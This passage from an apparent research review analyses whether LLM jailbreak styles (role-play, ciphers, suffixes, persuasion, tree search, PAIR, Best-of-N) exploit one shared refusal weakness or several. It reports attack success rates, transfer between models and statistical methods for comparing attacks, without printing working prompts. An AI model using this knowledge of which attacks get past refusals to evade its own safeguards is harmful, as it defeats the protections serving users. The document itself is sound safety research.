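to the refusal score. For a style that never lowered the signal, this is zero. Adding a fixed push of size c to the signal instead adds w_i × c under every style, so a large enough push stops them all. Restoring a signal to its normal level can therefore separate attacks that a general push can't.

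Some experiments on role-play work roughly this way. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded a model's activations for a request with and without one part of the role-play, such as the scenario, then swapped them in both directions just before the answer began. But activations at that point may already contain the decision to refuse, so a test of separate causes would need to restore earlier signals.

A failed attempt to restore refusal is hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by switching off the three most prominent features that had appeared during each of four successful attacks. The model still didn't refuse in any case. The features may have been irrelevant, or, as the paper suggests, many other features may have had the same effect.

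A stronger test uses two interventions and two attack styles. Suppose style A lowers only signal 1 and style B lowers only signal 2.

| Intervention | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore signal 1 | Blocked | Still succeeds |
| Restore signal 2 | Still succeeds | Blocked |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Either row alone would be weak evidence. If restoring signal 1 blocks A but not B, B might be the stronger attack and need a bigger correction. The same objection applies to the training by Chua and colleagues, which nearly stopped PAIR but barely affected CodeAttack. The other row rules out that explanation for A and B, because B can't be harder to stop in general if another intervention stops only B. The researchers would also have to use the same requests for both styles and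 check that the model still answers harmless questions.

The shared-weakness view predicts that this pattern won't appear, because any strong enough repair of the common cause should block both styles. The distinct-weakness view predicts the pattern for most pairs of unrelated styles. The many-routes view predicts it only for interventions on early signals, not for those on the final refusal signal.

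One published experiment comes close to filling a single row. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied why models often refuse hazardous questions in open form but answer them in multiple-choice form. When they switched off ten attention heads that help select the answer letter in Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random heads in the same layers made little difference. The effect was small, and they did not test the same heads on role-play or ciphers. But the multiple-choice format also reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction by about two-thirds. A cause specific to one format may therefore weaken the same signal that other attacks weaken, as the many-routes view predicts.

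*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) comes closer to the full table, but it covers types of refusal instead of attack styles. In Gemma 2 9B, one set of features mainly controlled safety refusals, and another mainly controlled how the model deflects questions about itself. The separation was clearest at layer 20, and the paper takes it as evidence for two refusal circuits. At layer 31, however, removing the safety features also affected these deflections. The paper attributes this overlap to late layers that produce the language of refusal, but two circuits feeding a shared final stage could produce a similar overlap.

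Park and colleagues' result for attack styles is less clear-cut. They built a defence from the attention heads involved in the past-tense attack, and it also weakened two other attacks.

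## Whether different attack styles succeed on the same requests

The three positions also lead to predictions about which requests different attacks will get the same model to comply with. Researchers can test these predictions without looking inside the model, provided they try every attack on the same requests and account for some requests being harder to jailbreak than others.

### Correlation and request difficulty

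Suppose that attack A succeeds on a share p_A of the requests, attack B on a share p_B, and both on a share p_AB. The correlation between their results is

φ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

It is 0 when the attacks overlap only as much as chance would produce, and 1 when they succeed on exactly the same requests.

Now suppose that half the requests are easy and half are hard. Each attack succeeds on 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, so each succeeds on half of them overall. Among requests of equal difficulty, the success of one attack tells us nothing about the other. Both attacks then succeed on 81% of the easy requests (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% of the hard ones (0.1 × 0.1):

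p_AB = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41

φ = (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.64

The attacks' success on the same requests is highly correlated even though the attacks share no mechanism. The correlation comes entirely from mixing easy and hard requests, and would be zero within either group.

A correlation can also be misleadingly low. If attack A succeeds on 80% of requests and attack B on 20%, and all of B's successes are among A's, the overlap is as large as it can be. Yet φ is only 0.25, because the success rates differ.

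Randomness also lowers the correlation between attacks. Most models generate text partly at random, and many attacks search at random, so the same attack can succeed on a request in one run and fail in the next. The results of two different attacks are unlikely to match more closely than those of two runs of the same attack.

### Seven safeguards under one attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the effects of difficulty and randomness, although they compared defences, not attack styles. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, one at a time. These included a filter for improbable text, two probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts and answers). They attacked each safeguard by searching for a good combination of framing sentences to put before the request. They used 100 harmful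 requests and repeated every search three times.

The researchers point out that "two safeguards fail together" can refer to three different quantities:

- Co-vulnerability is the correlation between the requests that an attacker can get past each safeguard, using prompts tailored to that safeguard.
- Co-failure is the correlation between the safeguards' failures when both receive the same prompts.
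- The residual is the attacker's success rate against all the safeguards working together.

The baseline for co-vulnerability was how closely the attack's results matched across repeated runs. Three runs against the unprotected model gave correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, with a mean of 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this mean, by at most 0.026. Because the three baseline correlations differed by up to 0.094, none of the pairs clearly exceeded the baseline.

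The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero, because the guard stopped almost everything and so its results hardly varied. The other 15 pairs averaged 0.585, but this fell to 0.171 when Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. Request difficulty therefore accounted for 71% of the association.

They also estimated difficulty with a statistical model:

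log-odds(success) = α_d + u_i

Here α_d depends on the safeguard d, and u_i on how easy it is to elicit an answer to request i. If the safeguards shared only request difficulty, this model would predict an average correlation of 0.487. By this estimate, difficulty explains 83% of the association.

The share of the association removed by controlling for difficulty depends on the model under attack. It was only 34% for Llama 2 7B, which is harder to jailbreak. The attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests to that model, and the baseline ranged from 0.171 to 0.504 across pairs of runs. With so few successes, a handful of requests can change the result.

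Every safeguard received the same 800 prompts. Two safeguards blocked none of them, so their results correlated perfectly with each other and with those of the unprotected model. When the six safeguards other than the guard worked together, the attack succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% expected from their separate results.

Co-vulnerability is the nearest equivalent for attack styles. Co-failure has no direct equivalent because two attack styles never send the same prompt. The figures of 0.620 and 71% come from one attack, one model and one set of requests, so they don't apply to role-play and ciphers. The two controls still apply: comparing different attacks with repeated runs of the same attack, and accounting for request difficulty.

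### Two attacks on the same requests

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. The table compares the results of 300 attempts with each attack on the unprotected model.

| | Rewriting succeeded | Rewriting failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence search succeeded | 61 | 161 |
| Sentence search failed | 6 | 72 |

These counts give a correlation of about 0.21, where the highest possible value was 0.32 because the two attacks' success rates differ so much. The sentence search succeeded in 61 of the 67 cases where the rewriting attack did, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

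The weaker attack therefore mostly unlocked requests that the stronger one also unlocked, as we would expect if both exploit a shared weakness. But the same pattern would appear if some requests were simply easier to unlock than others. The sentence search also had about 30 times as many tries per request, which probably explains much of its advantage. Both attacks use readable text to surround or reword the request, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same is true of ciphers or meaningless suffixes.

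Adding the guard model almost eliminated the overlap. Both attacks succeeded in only 3 cases, while only rewriting succeeded in 55 and only the sentence search in 6. The guard flagged most of the framing sentences as jailbreaks but classified some rewritten requests as harmless. An external filter could likewise make two attacks on a commercial service appear unrelated, even if they exploit the same weakness in the model behind the filter.

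### How much requests differ in difficulty

Best-of-N repeats a request with random changes until the model complies, so the number of attempts measures how difficult the request is. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests and ranked the requests by how many attempts they took. Rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests are harder to get answered by almost any model. For a Llama 3 model with an additional defence called circuit breaking, the correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. Hughes and colleagues think this defence protects models in a qualitatively different way.

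These correlations are between models under a single attack style. They show that difficulty depends partly on the request, but they don't show that a request that is hard to jailbreak with Best-of-N is also hard to jailbreak with role-play.

Individual successes were much less reliable than the rankings. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, they got harmful answers only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. A single attempt per request is therefore a poor measure of whether an attack works on that request.

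Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates a request's difficulty from the luck of each attempt. If b is the request and a is one random variation of it, the probability of a harmful answer is

p_ba = min(1, e^(−α_b − η_ba/T))

α_b is a barrier that stays the same for every variation of a request, and η_ba is an extra barrier that changes with each variation. T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Averaging over the variations gives each request an overall difficulty.

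The spread in request difficulty varied greatly between models. A request one standard deviation harder than average was about 6.6 times less likely to succeed on each attempt in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 2 times in Gemma 2 9B. Request difficulty should therefore inflate the correlation between attacks much more in some models than in others.

Some of this spread seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. The factor was about 5.8 in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B but 1.4 in the base version. But the base model complied about half the time, which limited how much requests could differ. For most of these experiments, Biroli varied the prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent their tokens, so the figures may not hold for attacks that people write.

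### What combined attacks add

Researchers can also measure overlap by counting the requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. If the strongest attack succeeds on every request that the weaker ones do, adding the weaker ones doesn't raise this count. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested this with PAIR, which has three templates based on role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. They tried each template on 100 requests, allowing one, two or three rounds of rewriting.

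The last column below gives the coverage we would expect if the three templates succeeded independently, calculated from their separate success rates.

| Model | Rounds | Best template | At least one template | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
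| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The three templates' combined coverage is close to what we would expect if they succeeded independently, and far from what we would expect if the weaker templates succeeded only on requests where the best one did. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the templates succeed on different requests, but they didn't compare using three templates with running one template three times. PAIR's rewriting is partly random, so a second run of the same template would also succeed on new requests. If every request had a 24% chance of success with the best template on Mistral, three single-round runs of that template would cover 56% of requests, which is more than the three different templates covered together.

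The results suggest that request difficulty had little effect on these two models. If some requests had been much harder than others, the templates would have succeeded on the same requests much more often, even if they worked through different mechanisms. Random errors by the judge could have hidden some of the overlap.

The researchers then tested 36 variants of an attack that teaches the model a made-up code through examples and sends the request in that code. The variants used different codes and numbers of examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% of requests, and all 36 together succeeded on 43%. The mean success rate was 2.69% per variant, so if the variants had succeeded independently, together they would have succeeded on at least 62% of requests. The successes therefore overlapped considerably here, though all the variants belong to one style.

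On Mistral, the best variant succeeded on 81% of requests, and at least one of the 36 variants succeeded on every request. But the best variant left every letter unchanged, so the request was not in code. Most of the variants that did change letters succeeded rarely or never. Combining variants can therefore mix different causes of failure, because a weakly protected model may answer the readable version but fail to understand the coded one.

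### Differences between topics and languages

Overlap can also be studied by topic. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks included tree search, which tries many prompts and develops the promising ones; a persuasion attack, which rewrites the request once without feedback; and fixed transformations such as ciphers and role-play templates. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

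| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (some topics only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Tree search was the strongest attack on all three models, but the models differed much more in their resistance to persuasion than to tree search. A general weakening of refusal does not easily explain this. If refusal signals follow a bell curve across requests, a shift large enough to raise persuasion's success rate from 0.42% to 7.63% would also have raised tree search's from 5.02% to about 33%, but it rose only to 8.75%.

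Fable 5 also returned more empty replies than Fable 5.1, but this doesn't explain the gap in persuasion. Among attempts that received an answer, persuasion succeeded 0.69% of the time with Fable 5 and 9.50% with Fable 5.1. A more serious problem is that Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and that model may have been better at persuasion. Other models also differ in which styles work best. *PIG* (2025), for example, found that the most successful of 29 methods differed between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

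Franco's results by category allow a rough comparison of tree search and persuasion within each model. Across the ten categories, the two attacks' success rates have a correlation of 0.84 in Fable 5.1, 0.55 in Opus 4.8 and 0.35 in Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is weak evidence because persuasion succeeded only 33 times on that model.

Tree search and persuasion tend to do well on the same topics, with some clear exceptions. Against Opus 4.8, tree search did best on requests that endanger children, succeeding on 18.6% of them. Persuasion succeeded on only 2.9% of these, close to its average for that model, and did best on cybersecurity. Ten topics are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and two attacks can do well on the same topic while succeeding on different requests within it.

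Results from the MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues suggest that a topic's rate of unsafe responses to plain requests is a poor guide to its rate under attack. For plain requests, the rate ranged from 1.56% for violent crime to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range across topics narrowed to 14.78%–22.66%. The rate rose most for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, which models had refused most reliably, and fell only for sexual content.

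Across the 11 topics, the rates before and after the attacks correlate at only about 0.50. Controlling for how often a model answers the plain request will therefore leave much of the difference in difficulty between topics. Some of the narrowing may also come from the judge's false alarms, which can raise the rate for any topic. The benchmark reports results by attack category and by topic separately, so we can't tell whether role-play and encodings work on different topics.

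Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tried two attacks on six models, using the same harmful requests translated into nine other languages. One attack rewrites the request as a logical expression, and the other uses a template that forbids refusals and adds an optimised suffix. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to 200 requests for two of the models.

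| Model and language | Plain request | Logical expression | Template with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 4.0% | 61.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 6.0% | 54.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o, Bengali | 8.0% | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, English | 13.5% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Turkish | 28.0% | 59.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Telugu | 49.5% | 27.0% | 81.5% |

In GPT-4o, the logical attack worked about equally well in English and Bengali, but the template worked far better in Bengali. In Llama, the logical attack was much less successful in Telugu than in English, while the template was much more successful. A single number therefore can't describe how difficult a request is in a given language, because the difficulty depends on the attack.

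This fits the distinct-weakness and many-routes views better than the simplest shared-weakness view, but differences in ability could also explain it. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand complicated attacks better in languages with more training data, so Llama may have failed to interpret the logical expressions in Telugu.

### How judges distort the comparison

All these comparisons depend on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, with 50 requests for each, and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third uses a language model to check whether the answer is specific and convincing. The table shows the results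 for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) was the most successful of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the least successful according to the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna answers that the classifier's selection method had chosen, and 31 were just the request translated back into English, with no refusal and no harmful help.

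Neither set of scores would give a useful correlation for this attack. In one set, the attack succeeds almost every time, which leaves too few failures to compare with those of another attack. In the other, from the model judge, it succeeds in only 4 of 150 cases, which is too few to show a pattern.

Random errors hide overlap even when an attack has a moderate success rate. Let h be the share of harmful answers that a judge correctly flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the errors are independent, the top line of the correlation formula shrinks by a factor of

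(h − f)²

The MLCommons judge has an h of 0.836 and an f of 0.379, which would reduce the correlation in the earlier example from 0.64 to about 0.14.

Errors that depend on the request can create overlap instead, for example if a judge marks almost any answer about a certain topic as harmful. Researchers can't correct for both kinds of error with one overall error rate. They need people to check answers from each attack, including several answers to the same request.

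Alotaibi and Ahmed made a check of this kind by replacing the automated labels for 584 of the 2,400 results with a person's labels. The baseline correlation fell only from 0.620 to 0.594, and none of the pairs without the guard model then exceeded it. Judge error therefore doesn't seem to explain their main result, although one of the two researchers did the labeling.

The number of attempts matters as well. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, without any jailbreak. According to the model judge, at least one answer was harmful for half of them. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

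1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts. Two attacks could therefore succeed on the same requests because both make many attempts, even if their transformations contribute nothing.

### The missing comparison of attack styles

No one appears to have published a matrix of correlations between attack styles that accounts for request difficulty. The closest equivalent is in *MetaCipher* (2025), which compares the requests that different ciphers unlock in the same model to choose ciphers that complement each other. It measures the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of requests that both ciphers unlock divided by the number that at least one unlocks.

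This index is a poor measure of a shared cause because it rises with the success rate. Two independent attacks have an expected index of about 0.33 if each succeeds on half the requests, and about 0.82 if each succeeds on 90%. The attacks in *MetaCipher* are all ciphers, so a high index would not show whether ciphers and role-play succeed on the same requests.

Records of people attacking models are even harder to use. In the data collected by Giarrusso and colleagues, framing a request as harmless was the only technique that appeared in successful attacks on each of nine tasks, but more participants also used it than any other technique. People chose their own techniques and often combined several, so the data can't show what would have happened if everyone had tried each technique on each task.

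Some existing datasets are much better suited to the purpose. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests, for example, so researchers could compare every pair of methods. They could estimate difficulty with a Rasch model, which testing experts use to separate the difficulty of exam questions from the ability of students. For attack j and request i, it takes the form

log-odds(success) = a_j − b_i

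where a_j is the strength of the attack and b_i is the difficulty of the request. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) already uses a Rasch model to predict which jailbreaks will succeed. Its predictions improved when it also used information about how models' behaviour is related, so strength and difficulty don't capture everything.

To build the matrix, researchers would compare two attacks at a time. They would estimate each request's difficulty from all the other attacks, then measure how much the two attacks still succeed on the same requests after accounting for that difficulty. They would also run each attack several times, so they could compare the agreement between styles with the agreement between runs of the same style.

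Low success rates would limit what a comparison of successful requests could show. An attack that works on 4% of 300 requests has 12 successes, and two unrelated attacks at that rate would have only about 0.5 successes in common on average. Franco's data would help because tree search and persuasion were each tried on all 7,826 requests. In Fable 5.1 they succeeded 685 and 597 times, so about 52 shared successes would be expected by chance. A count far above 52 would show more overlap than chance predicts, and the requests on which only one attack worked would show where the two differ.

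Even a complete matrix of results for every attack on every request could not settle whether the attacks exploit one shared weakness or several. In the simplest shared-weakness model, a request's difficulty is the strength of its refusal signal, so controlling for difficulty also removes the correlation that would be evidence of a shared weakness. If no correlation remained, either explanation could still be true.

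A remaining correlation would be more informative if it appeared only within some groups of styles, such as between ciphers and code attacks but not between ciphers and personas. A single refusal signal could not produce that pattern, but either of the other two views could explain it.

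## Whether transfer between models reveals a shared weakness

A jailbreak transfers when a prompt that works on one model also works on another. Transfer directly shows that the two models share a weakness, but not that different attack styles exploit the same weakness. Researchers study that overlap by comparing several attacks on one model, whereas transfer studies compare one attack across several models.

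Whether attacks transfer between models does not establish whether they exploit the same weakness within a model. Suppose safety training for two models included too few ciphers and too little role-play. A cipher and a role-play template would each transfer between the models, even though the two attacks exploit separate gaps. Now suppose every attack on either model works by weakening a single refusal signal, but the wordings that weaken it differ between the models. No attack would transfer, although each model has only one weakness.

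Transfer can still help show whether jailbreaks exploit one weakness or several. If some jailbreak styles transfer much better than others, they probably don't all depend on the same property of a model. Researchers can also vary what two models have in common, such as their data or their safety training, and see which of these an attack needs in order to transfer.

### Why suffixes transfer

Transfer became widely known in 2023, when Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open-weight models and found that the same suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* cites their work as the empirical demonstration that attacks transfer between models.

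*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several explanations of transfer from earlier research on image classifiers. One, from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that different models learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disrupt. For suffixes, the 2025 paper reports three properties that strongly correlate with transfer. The first is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix, the second is how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction, and the third is the size of the shift at right angles to it. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted transfer only weakly. These findings fit the shared-weakness view, but they cover only one style of attack.

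A failure to transfer can also be misleading, because two models can have the same weakness even if an attack on the internal representations of one fails on the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently. The paper also describes attacks on a language model's internal representations, instead of its prompt, that jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on others.

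### Similar models and strong jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran the largest study of why jailbreaks transfer, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found two predictors of transfer: how strong the jailbreak is on the first model, and how similarly the two models represent harmless text.

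An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the method in detail. The researchers applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). A prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. The distinction matters because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

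To measure similarity, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activation at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If G and G′ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in two models, then

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This score is 1 if the models share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. It can compare models of different sizes because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours, not on the activations.

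They then used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Every pair of very similar models had a high score. Scores for less similar pairs varied widely, and some were also high. The relationship between model similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

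An audience member objected that a model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, which makes a correlation found with them more impressive, but accepted that counterexamples are possible. Another problem is that the AUROC pools all attacks and requests. If some templates are strong on every model and some requests are easy on every model, strength on one model will predict success on another even if the two models share no more specific similarity.

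To test causation, Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another. They fine-tuned a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included no jailbreaks and none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Across three pairs of models from different families, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14. In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

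Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. Suffixes optimised on the student did too. Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

The transfer results could have another explanation. The measure averages success on the teacher over the prompts that are strong on the student, and fine-tuning changes which prompts are strong. If fine-tuning makes the student harder to jailbreak, only unusually powerful prompts still count as strong, and these may work on many models.

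In one case from Angell's talk, the set of qualifying prompts must have changed. An amoral persona template had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was fine-tuned on Llama's harmless answers, it resisted the template much better. Prompts using that template would then drop out of the average, which would raise the measured transfer to Llama. Qwen may have acquired Llama's resistance, as the researchers suggest, or it may have become harder to jailbreak in general. Fine-tuning Qwen on a third model's answers would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts a larger gain in transfer to the model that Qwen imitates.

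### Personas and ciphers

In the published version, Angell and colleagues also report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

If so, the two styles depend on different things, which counts against the simplest shared-weakness view but is compatible with the many-routes view.

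But the models also differ in how well they can read ciphers, and the smallest has only 0.5 billion parameters. In his talk, Angell gave the example of a model that misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and gave harmless advice. A cipher could therefore fail to transfer even if it exploits the same weakness in refusal as the persona.

Personas don't transfer everywhere either. The amoral persona template was very strong on only three to six of the 20 models. In the talk, Angell also used "persona-based" broadly enough to include attacks in which another model rewrites the request to appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose. The comparison may therefore be closer to one between readable and unreadable text than one between role-play and ciphers.

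### Repeating the same training

Models from different developers differ in data, architecture and safety training, so it's hard to tell which of these determines whether an attack transfers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) separates some of these factors by training many small models in nearly the same way.

Chang and colleagues started with 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. DataDecide includes three pretraining runs for each recipe, with different random seeds that set the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each of these 75 base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150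 models.

They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they calculated each model's non-refusal rate, the share of coherent answers that a judge did not label as refusals. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models to see whether the same prompts jailbroke both.

With only 20 answers per prompt, the rates contain random error, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers used a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

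corrected r = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models' rates. To estimate reliability, the researchers split a model's 20 answers into two sets of ten and correlated the rates from each set. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 answers is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

For one data recipe, models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, with reliabilities around 0.945. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives a corrected correlation of about 0.984. This removes the effect of sampling few answers, but not the effect of systematic errors by the judge.

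The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. In the second row, a prompt "reliably" breaks a model if the non-refusal rate is at least 90%. The third row covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model, and gives the other model's non-refusal rate on them as a share of the first model's. The last row covers pairs of attack templates whose success rates differ by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, and shows how often their order is reversed on the other.

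| | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same data | Different runs, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Relative rate on the first model's weakest tenth | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Template order reversed | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Repeating the pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The same ordering appeared in all 25 data recipes. Repeating the pretraining also lowered the correlation in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, by 0.204 and 0.211 respectively.

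The random seed explains little of this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the initial weights and data order the same but left small differences in the order of arithmetic on the graphics processors. The corrected correlation among models from these three runs was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for models trained on the same data with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order did not detectably raise the correlation. Tiny numerical differences early in training seem enough to change which jailbreaks work.

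A pretraining run's weaknesses mostly persist when the order of later safety training changes. The researchers used only non-refusal rates to pick out, from 75 candidates, the other model from the same pretraining run, and they succeeded for every model. With only 50 random prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time. *One Leak Away* (2025) finds a related pattern in models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B Chat, where the original model's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen fine-tuned model.

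### The best template changes between runs

The prompts included 91 templates written by people. The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of model pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. By chance, the figure would be about 1%. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts, but this noise affects both kinds of pair.

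Chang and colleagues show that the ranking of attacks by effectiveness can change even when the data and safety training are the same. This weakens one argument for distinct weaknesses, which is that the most effective attacks differ between models, as Kirch and colleagues found. If a different attack works best on a second model, that is poor evidence that the second model's developer trained against the attack that worked best on the first, unless the difference is very large. Even leads of more than 20 points were reversed in 8.9% of comparisons between runs on the same data.

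The data recipe affects how often a model breaks more than it affects which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise.

The average rate also seems to reflect a model's general behaviour. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* compared the answers of 79 models and predicted each model's attack success rate from the rates of the models that answered most similarly. Answers about one topic helped predict success rates on others, and answers to harmless prompts worked about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. A shared weakness could produce this pattern, but so could several separate weaknesses that more careful developers reduce together.

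### Templates, requests and their combinations

Some of the agreement between runs has a simple explanation. Strong templates tend to work on every model, and every model tends to refuse the most blatant requests. Chang and colleagues removed both effects using 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 requests into one of the 91 templates. For each model they fitted

v_tq = m + a_t + b_q + e_tq

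where v_tq is the non-refusal rate for template t with request q, m is a constant, a_t is the strength of the template and b_q is how easy the request is. The remainder, e_tq, shows whether this particular combination works better or worse than its parts would suggest.

On these prompts, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.210 higher than between models from different runs on the same data. When the researchers correlated only the remainders, the gap rose to 0.525.

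Removing variation common to all runs can widen the gap between the within-run and between-run correlations, even if the differences between runs stay the same size. Suppose the total variation in non-refusal rates is 1.00, of which 0.78 is common to all runs, 0.20 is specific to each run, and 0.02 changes with the order of safety training. The correlation is then 0.98 within a run and 0.78 between runs, a gap of 0.20. If templates and requests account for 0.60 of the 0.78, removing them reduces the total to 0.40 and widens the gap to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

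The increase to 0.525 therefore means that much of what remains after removing template strength and request difficulty is specific to the run. It doesn't mean that runs disagree more than they first appeared to. The run-specific part can't just be sampling noise, because models from the same run agree on it.

These results fit both views. Supporters of a shared weakness can point to the large common component. Even models with different data and different runs had a correlation of 0.779, and a prompt that worked especially well on one usually worked almost as well on another. A single refusal signal that strong templates lower and blatant requests raise would produce this pattern, but several separate gaps would too if the same safety training left them in every model.

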